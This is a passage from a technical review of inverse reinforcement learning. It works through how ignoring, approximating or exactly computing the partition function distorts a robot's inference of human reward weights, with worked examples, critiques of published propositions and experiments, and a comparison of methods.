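A designer who knows m and S can put the approximation to log Z back into the log-likelihood instead of dropping it. Apart from a constant, this gives

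L(θ) ≈ K[βθ·(Φ̄ − m) − (β²/2) θᵀSθ]

If θ may have any length, setting the gradient β(Φ̄ − m) − β²Sθ to zero gives the estimate

θ̂ = S⁻¹(Φ̄ − m)/β

For the first person above, multiplying (1.2, 0.4) by S⁻¹ gives (0.3, 0.4), and dividing that by β = 0.5 gives the true weights, (0.6, 0.8). The correction is exact here because the log Z of a Gaussian has no terms beyond second order. For other distributions, it is an approximation that improves as β decreases.

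The correction needs very little computation, because one sample of the available trajectories gives both m and S, and neither depends on θ or β. With ten features, the designer has to store 65 numbers. A wrong guess of β changes the length of θ̂ but not its direction. If θ must have length one, however, β does affect the direction, because the best estimate is then (βS + λI)⁻¹(Φ̄ − m), where I is the identity matrix and λ is chosen to make the length one.

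With a flat prior, the corrected posterior is a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance S⁻¹/(β²K). Its width varies with direction, like the exact posterior's but unlike the shortcut's. A Gaussian approximation can lose information. When Merker and colleagues replaced their belief from demonstrations with the closest Gaussian and changed nothing else, they recovered less reward. They fitted that Gaussian to samples of θ with length at most one, so the loss may be different for this correction.

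The formula fails if S has no inverse, which happens when one feature is an exact linear function of the others. A Gaussian prior on θ solves this because it adds a positive number to each diagonal entry of the matrix before the inversion.

### Whitening changes the prior

Another way to remove the second-order error is to transform the features until they satisfy the condition. Whitening subtracts the mean and then rescales and mixes the features so that they have variance one in every direction:

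Ψ(ξ) = S^(−1/2)(Φ(ξ) − m)

Ignoring Z and averaging these new features gives an estimate that points along S⁻¹(Φ̄ − m) when translated back into the original features. This is the direction of the unconstrained correction above.

Whitening also changes the robot's prior over θ. The reward θ·Φ equals η·Ψ plus a constant, where η = S^(1/2)θ are the weights on the whitened features. Z is constant to second order only if every candidate η has the same length. The designer can meet this condition with a uniform prior on the unit sphere for η, but the resulting prior on θ is no longer uniform on the unit sphere. With variances 4 and 1, η is (2θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are now the entries of θ. The prior probability that the person cares more about the first feature than the second falls from 0.5 to 0.30. The designer could keep the original prior on θ by converting it to a prior on η, but the candidate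 η would then lie on an ellipse instead of the unit circle, and the full second-order error would return.

The whitened prior has the advantage of not depending on units, whereas a uniform prior on the original weights changes if the designer records one distance in centimetres instead of metres. But S describes the available trajectories, so the whitened prior makes the person's likely tastes depend on them. For the same person, it allows a large weight on the distance to the nearest wall in a narrow corridor, where that distance hardly varies, but only a small weight in a wide hall.

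*All-but-the-Top* uses the cruder method of removing the two or three directions in which the word vectors vary most. This would be a mistake for rewards, because it would mean assuming that nobody cares about the directions that demonstrations are most informative about.

### The cup example

Hoegerman and Losey's cup example is small enough to check each step exactly. As before, the features at angle s are −5(s + 1) and −(π/2 − s), and the two equally likely candidates are θ = (1, 0) for horizontal and θ = (0, 1) for vertical. The person holds the cup horizontally (s = 0), and β = 1.

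The two partition functions are

Z(1, 0) = ∫ exp(−5(s + 1)) ds = 0.00135

Z(0, 1) = ∫ exp(−(π/2 − s)) ds = 0.792

where both integrals run from 0 to π/2. Their logarithms differ by 6.38, and this is the error in the log odds from each demonstration when the robot ignores Z.

The average angle is π/4, so centring turns the features into −5(s − π/4) and s − π/4. The variance of s is 0.206, so the variances of the features are 5.14 and 0.206. The second-order correction is half their difference, or 2.47.

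| Treatment of Z | Log odds of horizontal | Belief in horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.95 | 95% |
| Ignored | −3.43 | 3% |
| Ignored, centred features | 4.71 | 99% |
| Second-order correction | 2.24 | 90% |

Centring cuts the error from 6.38 to 1.76 and makes the robot favour the right answer, but too confidently. The centred shortcut assumes that the two possible people have opposite preferences of equal strength. The person who wants the cup vertical actually has a much weaker preference, and is only 4.8 times as likely to hold it vertically as horizontally, while the person who wants it horizontal would almost never hold it vertically. A horizontal cup is therefore weaker evidence than a vertical one. The second-order term accounts for this but overcorrects by 0.70.

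The error matters more when the person holds the cup at an angle. With exact Z, the robot favours horizontal for any angle below 28 degrees. With the centred shortcut, it favours horizontal up to 45 degrees, so it is wrong for every angle between 28 and 45 degrees. With the second-order correction, the boundary is 21 degrees.

Adding more terms to the expansion would not improve the approximation. For the first feature, the exact value of log(Z/N) after centring is 1.87. The expansion gives 2.57 at second order, and adding the next three non-zero terms one at a time gives 1.25, 2.54 and 1.05. For this feature, the series converges only when β is below 0.8.

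The general formula for θ̂ fails in the cup example because both features are linear functions of s, so S has no inverse. Comparing two fixed candidates, as here, avoids the problem.

### Long trajectories

Trajectory features are sums over states, so they usually grow with trajectory length, which affects the expansion in the same way as a larger β. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) uses a similar expansion for sums of exponentials in which each exponent is a product of two numbers. The proof requires these numbers to be small. According to the paper, once they are of order one, all the terms of the series may be about the same size.

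How quickly the expansion fails depends on how similar the states within a trajectory are. Suppose a robot spends each of 50 steps in one of two rooms, with a feature of +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and β = 0.1. If it can change rooms freely, log(Z/N) is 50 log cosh(0.1), or 0.2496, and the second-order approximation gives 0.25. If it has to stay in the room it chose at the start, the total feature is +50 or −50, and log(Z/N) is log cosh(5), or 4.3, but the approximation gives 12.5.

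Real trajectories are more like the second case, because a robot's hand moves only a little between steps. If one trajectory averages 0.3 metres from a person and another averages 0.7, their summed distances over 21 points differ by 8.4 metres. At β = 1, a person who cares only about that distance would be over 4,000 times as likely to choose one trajectory as the other.

Replacing the sum with an average over steps doesn't help if all trajectories have the same number of steps. Averaging divides every feature by that number, so β has to be multiplied by it to describe the same person.

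### Large β and the best achievable reward

As β grows, Z depends less on the spread of the trajectories and more on the best one. Let h(θ) be the highest reward available under θ. Suppose that there are n trajectories and that each counts once in the sum. Z is then at least exp(βh(θ)), which is the best trajectory's own term, and at most n times that, which it would reach if every trajectory earned h(θ). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

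h(θ) ≤ (1/β) log Z(θ) ≤ h(θ) + (log n)/β

Therefore (1/β) log Z(θ) tends to h(θ) as β grows, which is the basis for methods that use the maximum in place of Z. However, β may have to be large before the two are close. With 4⁵⁰ action sequences, log n is about 69, so the bound is uninformative unless β times the differences in reward is well above 69.

The convex hull of the feature vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and h(θ) measures how far it extends from the origin in the direction θ. At leading order, log Z is constant only if the hull extends equally far in every direction, which makes it a ball centred at the origin. Trajectories whose feature vectors lie in the hull's interior don't affect log Z at this order, however many there are.

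A feature distribution can meet the conditions for small β but fail this one. Trajectories with feature vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have mean zero and equal variance in all directions, but their convex hull is a square. At β = 1, Z is 0.9 per cent larger at θ = (1, 0) than at a θ of the same length along the diagonal. At β = 10, it is more than nine times as large.

The reverse is also possible. The earlier walker's routes ended all the way round a circle, so the hull is a disc, but three times as many led due east as due west. As β grows, the ratio of Z for east to Z for west approaches 3. Ignoring Z still multiplies the odds by an unwarranted factor of up to 3 for each demonstration, though the evidence from a single demonstration can grow much larger than that.

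Centring on the mean is not always the best choice at large β. Suppose a feature is 0 for nine trajectories and 1 for the tenth. To make Z equal at θ = 1 and θ = −1, the designer has to centre the feature on 0.11 when β = 1, which is close to the mean of 0.1. The required centre rises to 0.39 at β = 10 and approaches 0.5, the midpoint of the range, as β increases further.

Centring the rewards for the cup still leaves an error that grows with β, even though the mean and the midpoint coincide. The best centred reward is 3.93 for the person who wants the cup horizontal and 0.79 for the other, so the log odds are wrong by about 3.14β. As β grows, the correct boundary between the two conclusions moves towards 15 degrees, but the centred shortcut leaves it at 45.

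### Checking the spread of log Z

A designer can measure the error before deciding whether to accept it. The designer samples trajectories from Ξ, computes their features and chooses a set of plausible weight vectors. For each weight vector θ, the designer averages exp(βθ·Φ) over the sample and takes the logarithm. Let D be the largest of these logarithms minus the smallest. Ignoring Z misstates the log odds between any two of the tested weight vectors by at most KD, because the likelihood contains Z to the power K.

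Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015), in *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models*, study language models trained so that the normaliser stays close to one for every input. They point out that, for log odds, a normaliser near zero is as harmful as one near infinity, and that only the logarithm reflects this. They also prove that forcing the normaliser to be nearly constant reduces accuracy only slightly when the model's predictions are close to uniform. They can train a model towards weights that keep the normaliser nearly constant, but a robot has to find the weights that the person actually has, so their result doesn't carry over to reward learning.

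KD should be compared with the log odds that the shortcut reports. For the uncentred cup, D is 6.38 and the reported log odds are 3.43 in favour of vertical, so the error is large enough to account for the whole conclusion, and in this case it does. After centring, D is 1.76 and the log odds are 4.71 in favour of horizontal, so the error is too small to reverse the conclusion. If the demonstrations are alike, the log odds grow with K as fast as the error does, so adding more won't change which candidate is ahead, but it will make the reported confidence less accurate. To keep the odds within a factor of two of their correct value, KD has to stay below 0.69, which allows 13 demonstrations when D = 0.05.

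Research on word vectors gives some idea of the values to expect. Papers often report the smallest Z divided by the largest, and D is the negative logarithm of this ratio. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) also uses the standard deviation of Z divided by its mean, which is close to the standard deviation of log Z when the variation is small. In *All-but-the-Top*, centring the vectors and removing their dominant directions raised the ratio from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. If trajectories had features like these, even the improved ratios could let ten demonstrations distort the odds by a factor of 1.7 for word2vec and 165 for GloVe.

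Both figures may be too low, because *All-but-the-Top* computed Z only at the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the word vectors. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) cites earlier findings that this choice makes the score depend heavily on the mean vector and on rotations unrelated to how evenly the vectors are spread. Sensitivity to the mean is useful for reward learning, since a non-zero mean makes Z vary. But eigenvectors can miss the variation entirely. In the earlier example with two trajectories, (1, 0) and (0, 1), these vectors are also eigenvectors, and Z is equal at both. The ratio is therefore 1, although at β = 1 Z varies by a factor of four over the whole circle. A safer set of test weights would include random directions, both directions along m, the shortcut's estimate and the corrected estimate.

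The sample also has to be large enough. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) proves that Z is nearly the same in every direction for a large set of word vectors whose directions are uniformly random and whose lengths are bounded. For n words, the mean of Z is at least n and its variance is at most of order n, so the relative fluctuations shrink like 1/√n. They also grow rapidly with β. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the typical error in Z from a sample of 10,000 trajectories is about 1.3 per cent at β = 1 and 90 per cent at β = 3.

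Even a large sample can miss the trajectories that contribute most to Z. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) describes finding a representative set of non-optimal trajectories as a key challenge in estimating Z. Suppose that, under one θ, one trajectory in a thousand earns a reward of 10 and the rest earn 0, while under another θ they all earn 0. At β = 1, the true difference in log Z is 3.1. A random sample of 100 trajectories will contain no high-reward trajectories nine times out of ten, and the check will then show no difference. To guard against this, the designer can plan the best trajectory for each tested θ and compare its reward with the best in the sample. If the planned trajectory earns much more, the sample is probably too unrepresentative to show that Z is nearly constant.

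## Methods that replace the partition function, and how they compare with ignoring it

### Exact computation by dynamic programming

When log Z varies too much to ignore, a robot can compute it, approximate it or arrange for it to cancel. Exact computation works when the states are discrete and the robot knows the dynamics. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(β × reward) over every path from state s to the destination d. Each of these paths begins with one step to some next state s′, so

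Z(s) = Σ exp(βr(s, s′)) Z(s′), summed over the next states s′, with Z(d) = 1

The partition function is Z(s) at the starting state. Writing V(s) for (1/β) log Z(s) turns the recursion into

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β(r(s, s′) + V(s′)))

This is the usual planning recursion with a smooth version of the maximum over next steps, so V(s) is called the soft value. The log of the partition function is β times the soft value of the starting state.

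Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to cars passing 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil. The recursion is linear in Z(s), so solving a system with one equation per location gives Z(s) exactly, even if drivers can loop and the number of paths is infinite. They also interpret the soft value V(s) differently. In their model, drivers always take the best route, but the observer can't see part of the reward that makes it best. If the unseen part follows a Gumbel distribution, V(s) is the total reward a driver at s can expect, including the unseen part.

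Suppose a driver at a junction can circle the block for a reward of −1 or drive to the destination for a reward of −2, with β = 1. The partition function Z sums the exponentiated rewards of the routes with no circuits, one circuit, two circuits and so on. It satisfies Z = e⁻¹Z + e⁻², which gives Z = 0.214. Such a sum converges only if all the eigenvalues of the matrix of step factors exp(βr) are smaller than one in absolute value. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues state that a solution exists whenever the matrix of the linear system has an inverse, but this doesn't guarantee convergence. If circling the block earned +0.5, the matrix would still have an inverse and the solution would be −0.209, although a sum of exponentials can't be negative and the true sum is infinite.

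When transitions are random, Snoswell and colleagues run a similar recursion forwards from the starting state, multiplying in the transition probabilities, and a second pass backwards. Together, the two passes give the probability of being in each state at each step, which is needed to compute the gradient. They found that the algorithms published by Ziebart and colleagues only approximate these probabilities, and that computing them exactly improved the learned rewards in their experiments.

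Their basic algorithm takes time proportional to |S|²|A|L², for |S| states, |A| actions and demonstrations of at most L steps. L is squared because the algorithm handles paths of different lengths separately. They reduce L² to L by padding shorter paths to L steps with a dummy state that has no reward. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the bound falls from 10 billion operations to 200 million.

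### Sampling trajectories

In a continuous space, the simplest estimate of Z draws N trajectories uniformly from Ξ and averages their exponentiated rewards:

Z_mean(θ) = (1/N) Σ exp(βR(ξᵢ, θ))

This estimates Z divided by the volume of Ξ, and the volume cancels because it doesn't depend on θ. Hoegerman and Losey point out that the robot has to know what Ξ contains. It also needs a model that predicts the outcome of each trajectory.

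In the earlier cup example, for the person who wants the cup horizontal and with β = 1, the typical error in Z is 54 per cent with ten random angles and 5.4 per cent with a thousand. The likelihood of K demonstrations contains Z to the power K, so keeping the error in the log-likelihood near 0.1 with ten demonstrations takes about 29,000 random angles, and the number required grows with the square of K.

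Z is much harder to estimate by uniform sampling when trajectories are high-dimensional. Suppose a trajectory consists of 20 independent angles, each with the same reward as the cup. Even with 770 billion samples, the typical error is as large as Z itself. Nearly all of Z comes from the small region where all 20 angles are close to horizontal, and uniform samples almost never land there.

Importance sampling draws trajectories from a distribution q that favours high rewards, and divides by q to correct for this:

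Z(θ) = E_q[exp(βR(ξ, θ))/q(ξ)]

If q were the demonstrator's own distribution P(ξ | θ), every term in the average would equal Z and one sample would be enough, but computing its density requires Z. A rough match still helps. If q falls off as exp(−4s) with the cup's angle s, where the ideal is exp(−5s), the error with ten samples drops from 54 per cent to 6 per cent.

But the same q gives an error of 186 per cent for the person who wants the cup vertical, against 14 per cent with uniform sampling, because q rarely draws vertical cups. Since a sampler that suits one θ can do worse than uniform sampling for another, guided cost learning, a method for neural rewards, keeps retraining a control policy on the current reward and draws its samples from that policy.

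### Using only the best trajectory

The maximum approximation replaces the integral with its largest value:

Z_max(θ) = exp(βh(θ))

Replacing Z with exp(βh(θ)), where h(θ) is the highest reward possible under θ, requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any θ. The likelihood of a demonstration becomes exp(−β(h(θ) − R(ξ, θ))), which depends only on how much reward the person gave up. Adding a constant to a feature has no effect, because it changes R and h by the same amount. That alone removes the largest error in the cup example. When the person holds the cup horizontally and β = 1, the robot's belief that they want it horizontal is 83 per cent with this method, 95 per cent with the exact Z and 3 per cent when Z is ignored.

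The approximation also brings back the old problem that we can't use a perfect demonstration to distinguish between the values of θ under which it is optimal, because they all get a likelihood of one.

Hoegerman and Losey claim in their Proposition 3 that the error from using the maximum goes to zero as β grows. Their proof writes Z as the best trajectory's term plus a finite number of smaller terms, all multiplied by the same constant. The claim holds for a finite set of trajectories with a single best one, because the smaller terms become negligible. But in a continuous space the best trajectory has no volume, so the integral comes from the trajectories around it. How many of those matter depends on how quickly the reward decreases away from the best trajectory, which can depend on θ.

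For the cup, the reward falls by 5 per radian away from horizontal under θ = (1, 0), and by 1 per radian away from vertical under θ = (0, 1). At large β this gives

Z(1, 0) ≈ Z_max(1, 0)/(5β) and Z(0, 1) ≈ Z_max(0, 1)/β

The β cancels when the robot compares the candidates, but the 5 does not. However large β becomes, the maximum understates the odds of horizontal by a factor of 5. (At β = 1 the factor is 3.96.)

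The error in the belief can still vanish as β grows. At large β, the correct odds of horizontal for a cup held at angle s are about 5 exp(β(π/2 − 6s)), and using the maximum gives the same expression without the 5. At any angle other than 15 degrees, the exponential goes to zero or infinity, so the missing factor stops affecting the belief. At exactly 15 degrees, the correct belief tends to 0.83, while the maximum gives 0.5. The maximum puts the boundary between the two conclusions at 15 degrees for every β, but the correct boundary is at 28 degrees for β = 1, 18 for β = 5 and 15.6 for β = 25.

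That correction depends on having two candidates that are far apart. Suppose instead that a robot has to learn how much someone cares about sideways and depth accuracy when reaching for a target. The hand misses by x sideways and y in depth, the features are −x²/2 and −y²/2, and the weights θ can be any non-negative vector of length one. The best reward is zero under every θ, so Z_max is always 1 and using it is the same as ignoring Z.

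Let the true weights be (0.8, 0.6). At large β, the person's misses follow normal distributions with variances 1/(0.8β) and 1/(0.6β), so the features average −0.625/β and −0.833/β. Multiplying by β gives the average log-likelihood under the maximum approximation:

−0.625θ₁ − 0.833θ₂

This expression is −1 at the true weights but reaches its maximum, −0.625, at (1, 0). With enough demonstrations, the robot concludes that the person doesn't care about depth, and its estimate is 37 degrees from the true weights. A larger β doesn't help, because β has dropped out of the expression. Proposition 3 holds the demonstration fixed while β grows, but a more consistent person also gives demonstrations closer to the target, and the two effects cancel.

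The full Laplace approximation keeps the missing factor:

Z(θ) ≈ exp(βh(θ)) · (2π/β)^(n/2) / √det H(θ)

Here n is the number of coordinates that describe a trajectory, and H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of −R at the best trajectory. In the reaching example, det H is θ₁θ₂. Including it adds ½ log(θ₁θ₂) to the average log-likelihood and moves the estimate to the correct value, (0.8, 0.6). Hoegerman and Losey note that Laplace's approximation can justify using the maximum, but this holds only if det H is the same for every θ. The formula also assumes one smooth peak away from any boundary. The cup's best angles are at the ends of its range, so the approximation there uses the slope of the reward instead of the second derivatives.

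According to Proposition 4, the maximum is at least as accurate as sampling as β goes to infinity. This is true for the cup. The closest of ten random angles to horizontal is 0.14 radians away on average, and so is the closest to vertical. At large β the sampled estimate depends almost entirely on these angles, which shifts the boundary between the conclusions by about 5 degrees on average, and increasing β never removes the shift. The paper's own test with ten samples is consistent with this, since sampling was more accurate at β = 0.5 and the maximum was more accurate at β = 5. But the proposition assumes a fixed number of samples. In the reaching example, a designer can make the sampling error as small as they like at any given β by drawing enough samples, but has no similar way to reduce the error of the maximum.

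### Making the constants cancel

Another approach never estimates Z. The exchange algorithm, from statistics, is a version of Metropolis–Hastings sampling that adds simulated demonstrations. It holds a current θ and proposes a nearby θ′, as usual. It then draws K auxiliary trajectories ξ′₁, …, ξ′_K independently from P(ξ | θ′), one for each real demonstration, and moves to θ′ with probability

min(1, [P(θ′)/P(θ)] · exp(β Σ (θ′ − θ)·(Φ(ξᵢ) − Φ(ξ′ᵢ))))

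The real demonstrations contribute a factor of (Z(θ)/Z(θ′))^K to the acceptance ratio. The auxiliary trajectories enter with θ and θ′ exchanged, so they contribute (Z(θ′)/Z(θ))^K, and the two factors cancel. In effect, the sampler favours θ′ if the real demonstrations fit θ′ better, relative to θ, than the auxiliary trajectories do.

The rule is exact for any number of demonstrations. When the sampler follows the correct posterior, the rate of moves from θ to θ′ with a given auxiliary set is proportional to the smaller of P(θ | D) Π P(ξ′ᵢ | θ′) and P(θ′ | D) Π P(ξ′ᵢ | θ). Swapping θ and θ′ does not change this minimum, so moves in the two directions balance.

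Drawing exactly from P(ξ | θ′) is usually impossible. Double Metropolis–Hastings, which Hoegerman and Losey brought from statistics to reward learning, runs a second sampler inside the first. It starts from one of the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the trajectory and accepts or rejects each change according to the reward under θ′. If this inner sampler runs for too few steps, the auxiliary trajectory stays close to the demonstration and the robot tends to learn too little. With one demonstration and no inner steps, the two trajectories are identical, the exponential equals one and the robot's belief never moves from the prior. A short inner run can also miss alternatives on the far side of an obstacle, which small changes to the demonstration may never reach.

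The printed algorithm also departs from the exchange algorithm by drawing a single auxiliary trajectory and counting it K times. The powers of Z still cancel algebraically, but detailed balance fails when K is greater than one.

The three trajectories from the start, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 3), show the effect. The demonstrator picks B, and the candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives the probability of candidate (0, 1), assuming a perfect inner sampler that always proposes the other candidate.

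| Demonstrations of B | Correct posterior, or K independent draws | One draw counted K times | Ignoring Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.99995 |

If one simulated trajectory is reused for every draw, the robot's belief stops improving after a few demonstrations. When K is large, the printed rule accepts θ′ almost exactly when the average demonstration supports it more strongly than the simulated trajectory does. More demonstrations make the average less variable, but the single simulated trajectory stays just as random, so the robot remains about as uncertain as that randomness makes it. Drawing K independent trajectories fixes this, but takes up to K times the computation for the inner sampler.

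The paper also covers sequences of corrections where each builds on the last. For these sequences, the auxiliary variable is a whole simulated dataset and the normalising constant appears only once, so the single draw is valid.

On the cup example, Double Metropolis–Hastings took 20 per cent longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of outer steps. It needs a model of the environment to simulate trajectories, but not a planner.

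### The 2023 experiments

Hoegerman and Losey compared ignoring Z, sampling, the maximum and Double Metropolis–Hastings in three simulated tasks. In Push, the reward traded off how far a robot arm pushed a box against how far the arm travelled. In Close, the features were the angle of a door and the arm's height above a table. In Pour, they were the distance travelled and how upright the arm held a cup of coffee. For each task, the researchers simulated 100 people with random weights. Each person gave three demonstrations drawn from the exponential model, with β at 5 or 25.

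Error was the distance between the true θ and the mean of the robot's posterior. Ignoring Z gave the largest error in every task at both values of β, and Double Metropolis–Hastings gave the smallest. In paired t-tests for Push at β = 5, Double Metropolis–Hastings had a lower error than ignoring Z, t(99) = 7.8; the maximum, t(99) = 3.7; and sampling, t(99) = 3.0.

Dividing these by √100 gives average differences of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.30 standard deviations. If the differences were roughly normal, Double Metropolis–Hastings did better than ignoring Z for about 78 per cent of the simulated people, but better than sampling for only about 62 per cent. Most of the benefit in this case came from accounting for Z at all, rather than from the choice of method.

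The simulated people followed the exponential model that the robots assumed, and the robots could predict the outcome of every trajectory accurately. Neither condition holds with real demonstrators. The error measure also favours cautious estimates. With two features and weights of length one, a robot that learns nothing and reports the centre of the circle has an error of 1, while a robot that confidently reports a random direction has an average error of 1.27. Ignoring Z therefore adds error through overconfidence as well as through a wrong direction, while a belief that is too wide, such as the one the printed rule produces, adds little. The paper does not establish how wide the beliefs were.

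In the user study, ten people from Virginia Tech, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks. In Press, the arm had to press a button, reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. In Reach, it offered the user coffee and then moved away. The third task was a version of Push. For each task, the participants watched the ideal motion for a given θ, then corrected the arm to teach it that motion. They did this for three values of θ.

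Treating the corrections as a connected sequence lowered the error for every method. With that treatment, Double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error and regret than each alternative (p < .001). A single auxiliary draw is valid in this version of the algorithm, so the flaw in the printed algorithm doesn't undermine the result.

The study had only ten participants, and its analysis may overstate the sample size. The test of connected against separate corrections has 29 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated 30 combinations of person and task as if they were 30 people. The paper reports p < .001 for this test, but the F value of 10.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. The participants had also just watched the ideal motion, so the study tests how well a robot recovers an assigned reward. This may be easier than recovering a reward that people hold themselves, without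 having seen the ideal motion.

### Recent methods without a trajectory-wide constant

Much recent work does not need the value of Z, because a policy trained on the current reward can be used to estimate the expected features in the gradient. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to update a neural reward after every demonstration. It replaces the logarithm of the sample estimate of Z with the average reward of the sampled trajectories. Each update then raises the reward of one demonstrated trajectory and lowers the reward of one trajectory from the current policy.

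They justify the replacement by proving that it gives an upper bound on the original objective, up to a constant. The bound can be loose, lying as much as 8.6 above the true value if rewards range over 10 units and the sampler is uniform. The gradient is a better justification because its average is exactly right when the policy matches the exponential model for the current reward. If the policy never changed and the reward were linear with weights of length one, the learned weights would be Φ̄ minus the policy's average features, scaled to length one. With a uniform sampler, this is the centred version of the average-features estimate.

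The method did well in simulated control tasks. On a scale where the expert scores 1, it averaged 0.68 on MountainCar and 0.50 on HalfCheetah during training. Guided cost learning, which keeps the importance-weighted Z, scored 0.25 and −0.23. ML-IRL, which also matches averages without computing Z, scored 0.25 and −0.32, so the method's advantage probably comes from its second-order updates after each demonstration, not from how it handles Z.

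A different approach builds a small partition function from a few trajectories. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) sums over only the demonstration and some trajectories that an optimal-control solver produces for earlier estimates of the weights. In its tests with a point moving around obstacles, the method kept only the latest solver trajectory, so the sum had two terms. The method converged in two to six rounds.

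A two-term sum does not estimate Z over all of Ξ. Used alone, it would keep pushing the weights along the difference between the two feature vectors, and the paper warns that a trajectory left out of the sum may be more probable than the demonstration. The method therefore penalizes large changes to the weights and accepts a change only if the solver's next trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. This check partly serves the same purpose as feature matching. When the researchers removed the penalty and the check, the method failed to recover a good cost function. The solver also generated the demonstrations, so the tests don't show how well the method works when human demonstrators make mistakes.

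Normalising over the actions in one state, as in the action-level models described earlier, avoids the sum over trajectories. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025), the log-likelihood is the expert's expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state. The soft value replaces log Z, so the difficult part becomes learning a value function.

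Chen and colleagues aim to make the demonstrations more probable with each change to the reward. They hold the current policy fixed, which makes the objective easy to evaluate, and subtract a penalty of Cε, where ε is the largest change in reward for any state and action. They prove that a change that increases this penalised objective also increases the true likelihood.

However, the penalty is too strong to allow any change. With a discount factor γ, changing the reward by ε can raise the unpenalised objective by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty is Cε, where C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², so it exceeds the gain for any γ above zero. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the gain is at most 200ε and the penalty is at least 80,000ε. The best step is therefore to leave the reward unchanged, which is why the likelihood never falls.

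Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable coefficient, so the proof no longer covers it. It still performed well, learning from one expert trajectory to control a simulated four-legged robot with an average return of 5,967, compared with the expert's 5,926. Most of the tests measure how well the policy imitates the expert, but a method can imitate well with the wrong reward. A better test of the reward added wind to a lunar-landing simulation after the reward had been learned, and a policy based on that reward usually still landed.

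Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) reduce the problem to classification and regression. In the action-level model, with β absorbed into the reward, the probability of action a in state s satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the action's soft long-run value. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

A classifier trained to predict the demonstrator's actions estimates π, and it normalises over the available actions automatically. The demonstrations don't determine V, so the designer has to add a convention. If one standard action a₀ has zero reward in every state, for example, then

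V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)]

where s′ follows from taking a₀ in s. Repeated regression on recorded transitions can solve this equation without a simulator. The estimates are poor for actions that the demonstrator rarely took, since the logarithm of a small probability magnifies any error in it.

The methods differ most in what they need to know about the environment:

| Method | What it needs | Main source of error |
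|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Discrete states and known transition probabilities | The assumed set of trajectories |
| Uniform sampling | A way to draw from Ξ and predict outcomes | Rare trajectories with high rewards |
| Importance sampling | A sampler with a known density | Regions the sampler seldom visits |
| Maximum | A planner for any θ | Trajectories near the best one |
| Laplace | A planner and second derivatives | Several peaks, or a peak at a boundary |
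| Double Metropolis–Hastings | A model that simulates trajectories | Too few inner steps |
| A few generated trajectories | An optimal-control solver and a dynamics model | Trajectories left out |
| Recursive or trust-region updates | The ability to run a policy, in the world or a simulator | A policy that lags behind the reward |
| Classification and regression | Recorded actions and next states | Actions the demonstrator rarely took |

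### When an exact constant still misleads

Even with an exact partition function, the model has choice-set misspecification if the partition function covers a different set of trajectories from those the demonstrator could have taken.

Suppose a person guides a robot's hand to show how high it should be, but can't lift it above 0.5 metres. The robot assumes that every height from 0 to 1 metre was available. The person wants the hand as high as possible, so they lift it to 0.5. With β = 10 and a reward equal to plus or minus the height, the correct odds are 148 to 1 that the person wants it high. If the robot computes Z exactly over the range it assumes, it gets odds of 1 to 1, because 0.5 is the middle of that range and is equally good evidence for either preference. If it ignores Z, it correctly infers that the person wants the hand high, but its odds of 22,000 to 1 are far too confident.

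Including an option that the person cannot carry out makes the weights that would favor it seem less likely. This is a particular risk for people with limited strength or reach, because a robot that overestimates what they can do will mistake their physical limits for preferences.

The length of a trajectory can cause the same problem. The sum used by Snoswell and colleagues covers every path up to the length of the longest demonstration, including paths that stop partway. That is appropriate if an episode may end at any moment, as they assume. But suppose someone walks through all four rooms of a building because the only exit is in the last one. With β = 1 and a reward of plus or minus 1 per room, using the sum gives odds of 20 to 1 that the person likes the rooms rather than dislikes them. The correct odds are even, because the person had no other way out. Ignoring Z is far worse, giving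 odds of nearly 3,000 to 1.

The set can also contain the right trajectories in the wrong proportions. Suppose a person can pass a table on the left (feature −1) or the right (feature +1), and the robot's model contains nine slightly different paths on the right and one on the left. If the person really chooses between two sides, then at β = 1, passing on the right should make a preference for the right 7.4 times as likely as a preference for the left. Counting all ten paths reduces this ratio to 1.8, because under that model even someone who preferred the left would often pass on the right by chance. Ignoring Z gives the correct ratio of 7.4, because Z is the same for both preferences when there are only two options.

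*LESS is More*, by Bobu and co-authors, weights options by their similarity to one another. This would correct for these near-copies, but a poor similarity measure would merge options that the person regards as different. Repeated paths don't affect the maximum approximation, since copies don't change the best reward. But it is especially sensitive to impossible options, because a single one can set the value of Z_max.

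In every method that samples, the sampler determines the choice set. In the user study, Hoegerman and Losey generated alternative corrections by randomly shifting the waypoints of the robot's initial trajectory. A person pushing a robot arm doesn't shift each waypoint independently, so those alternatives may poorly represent the corrections participants could have made.
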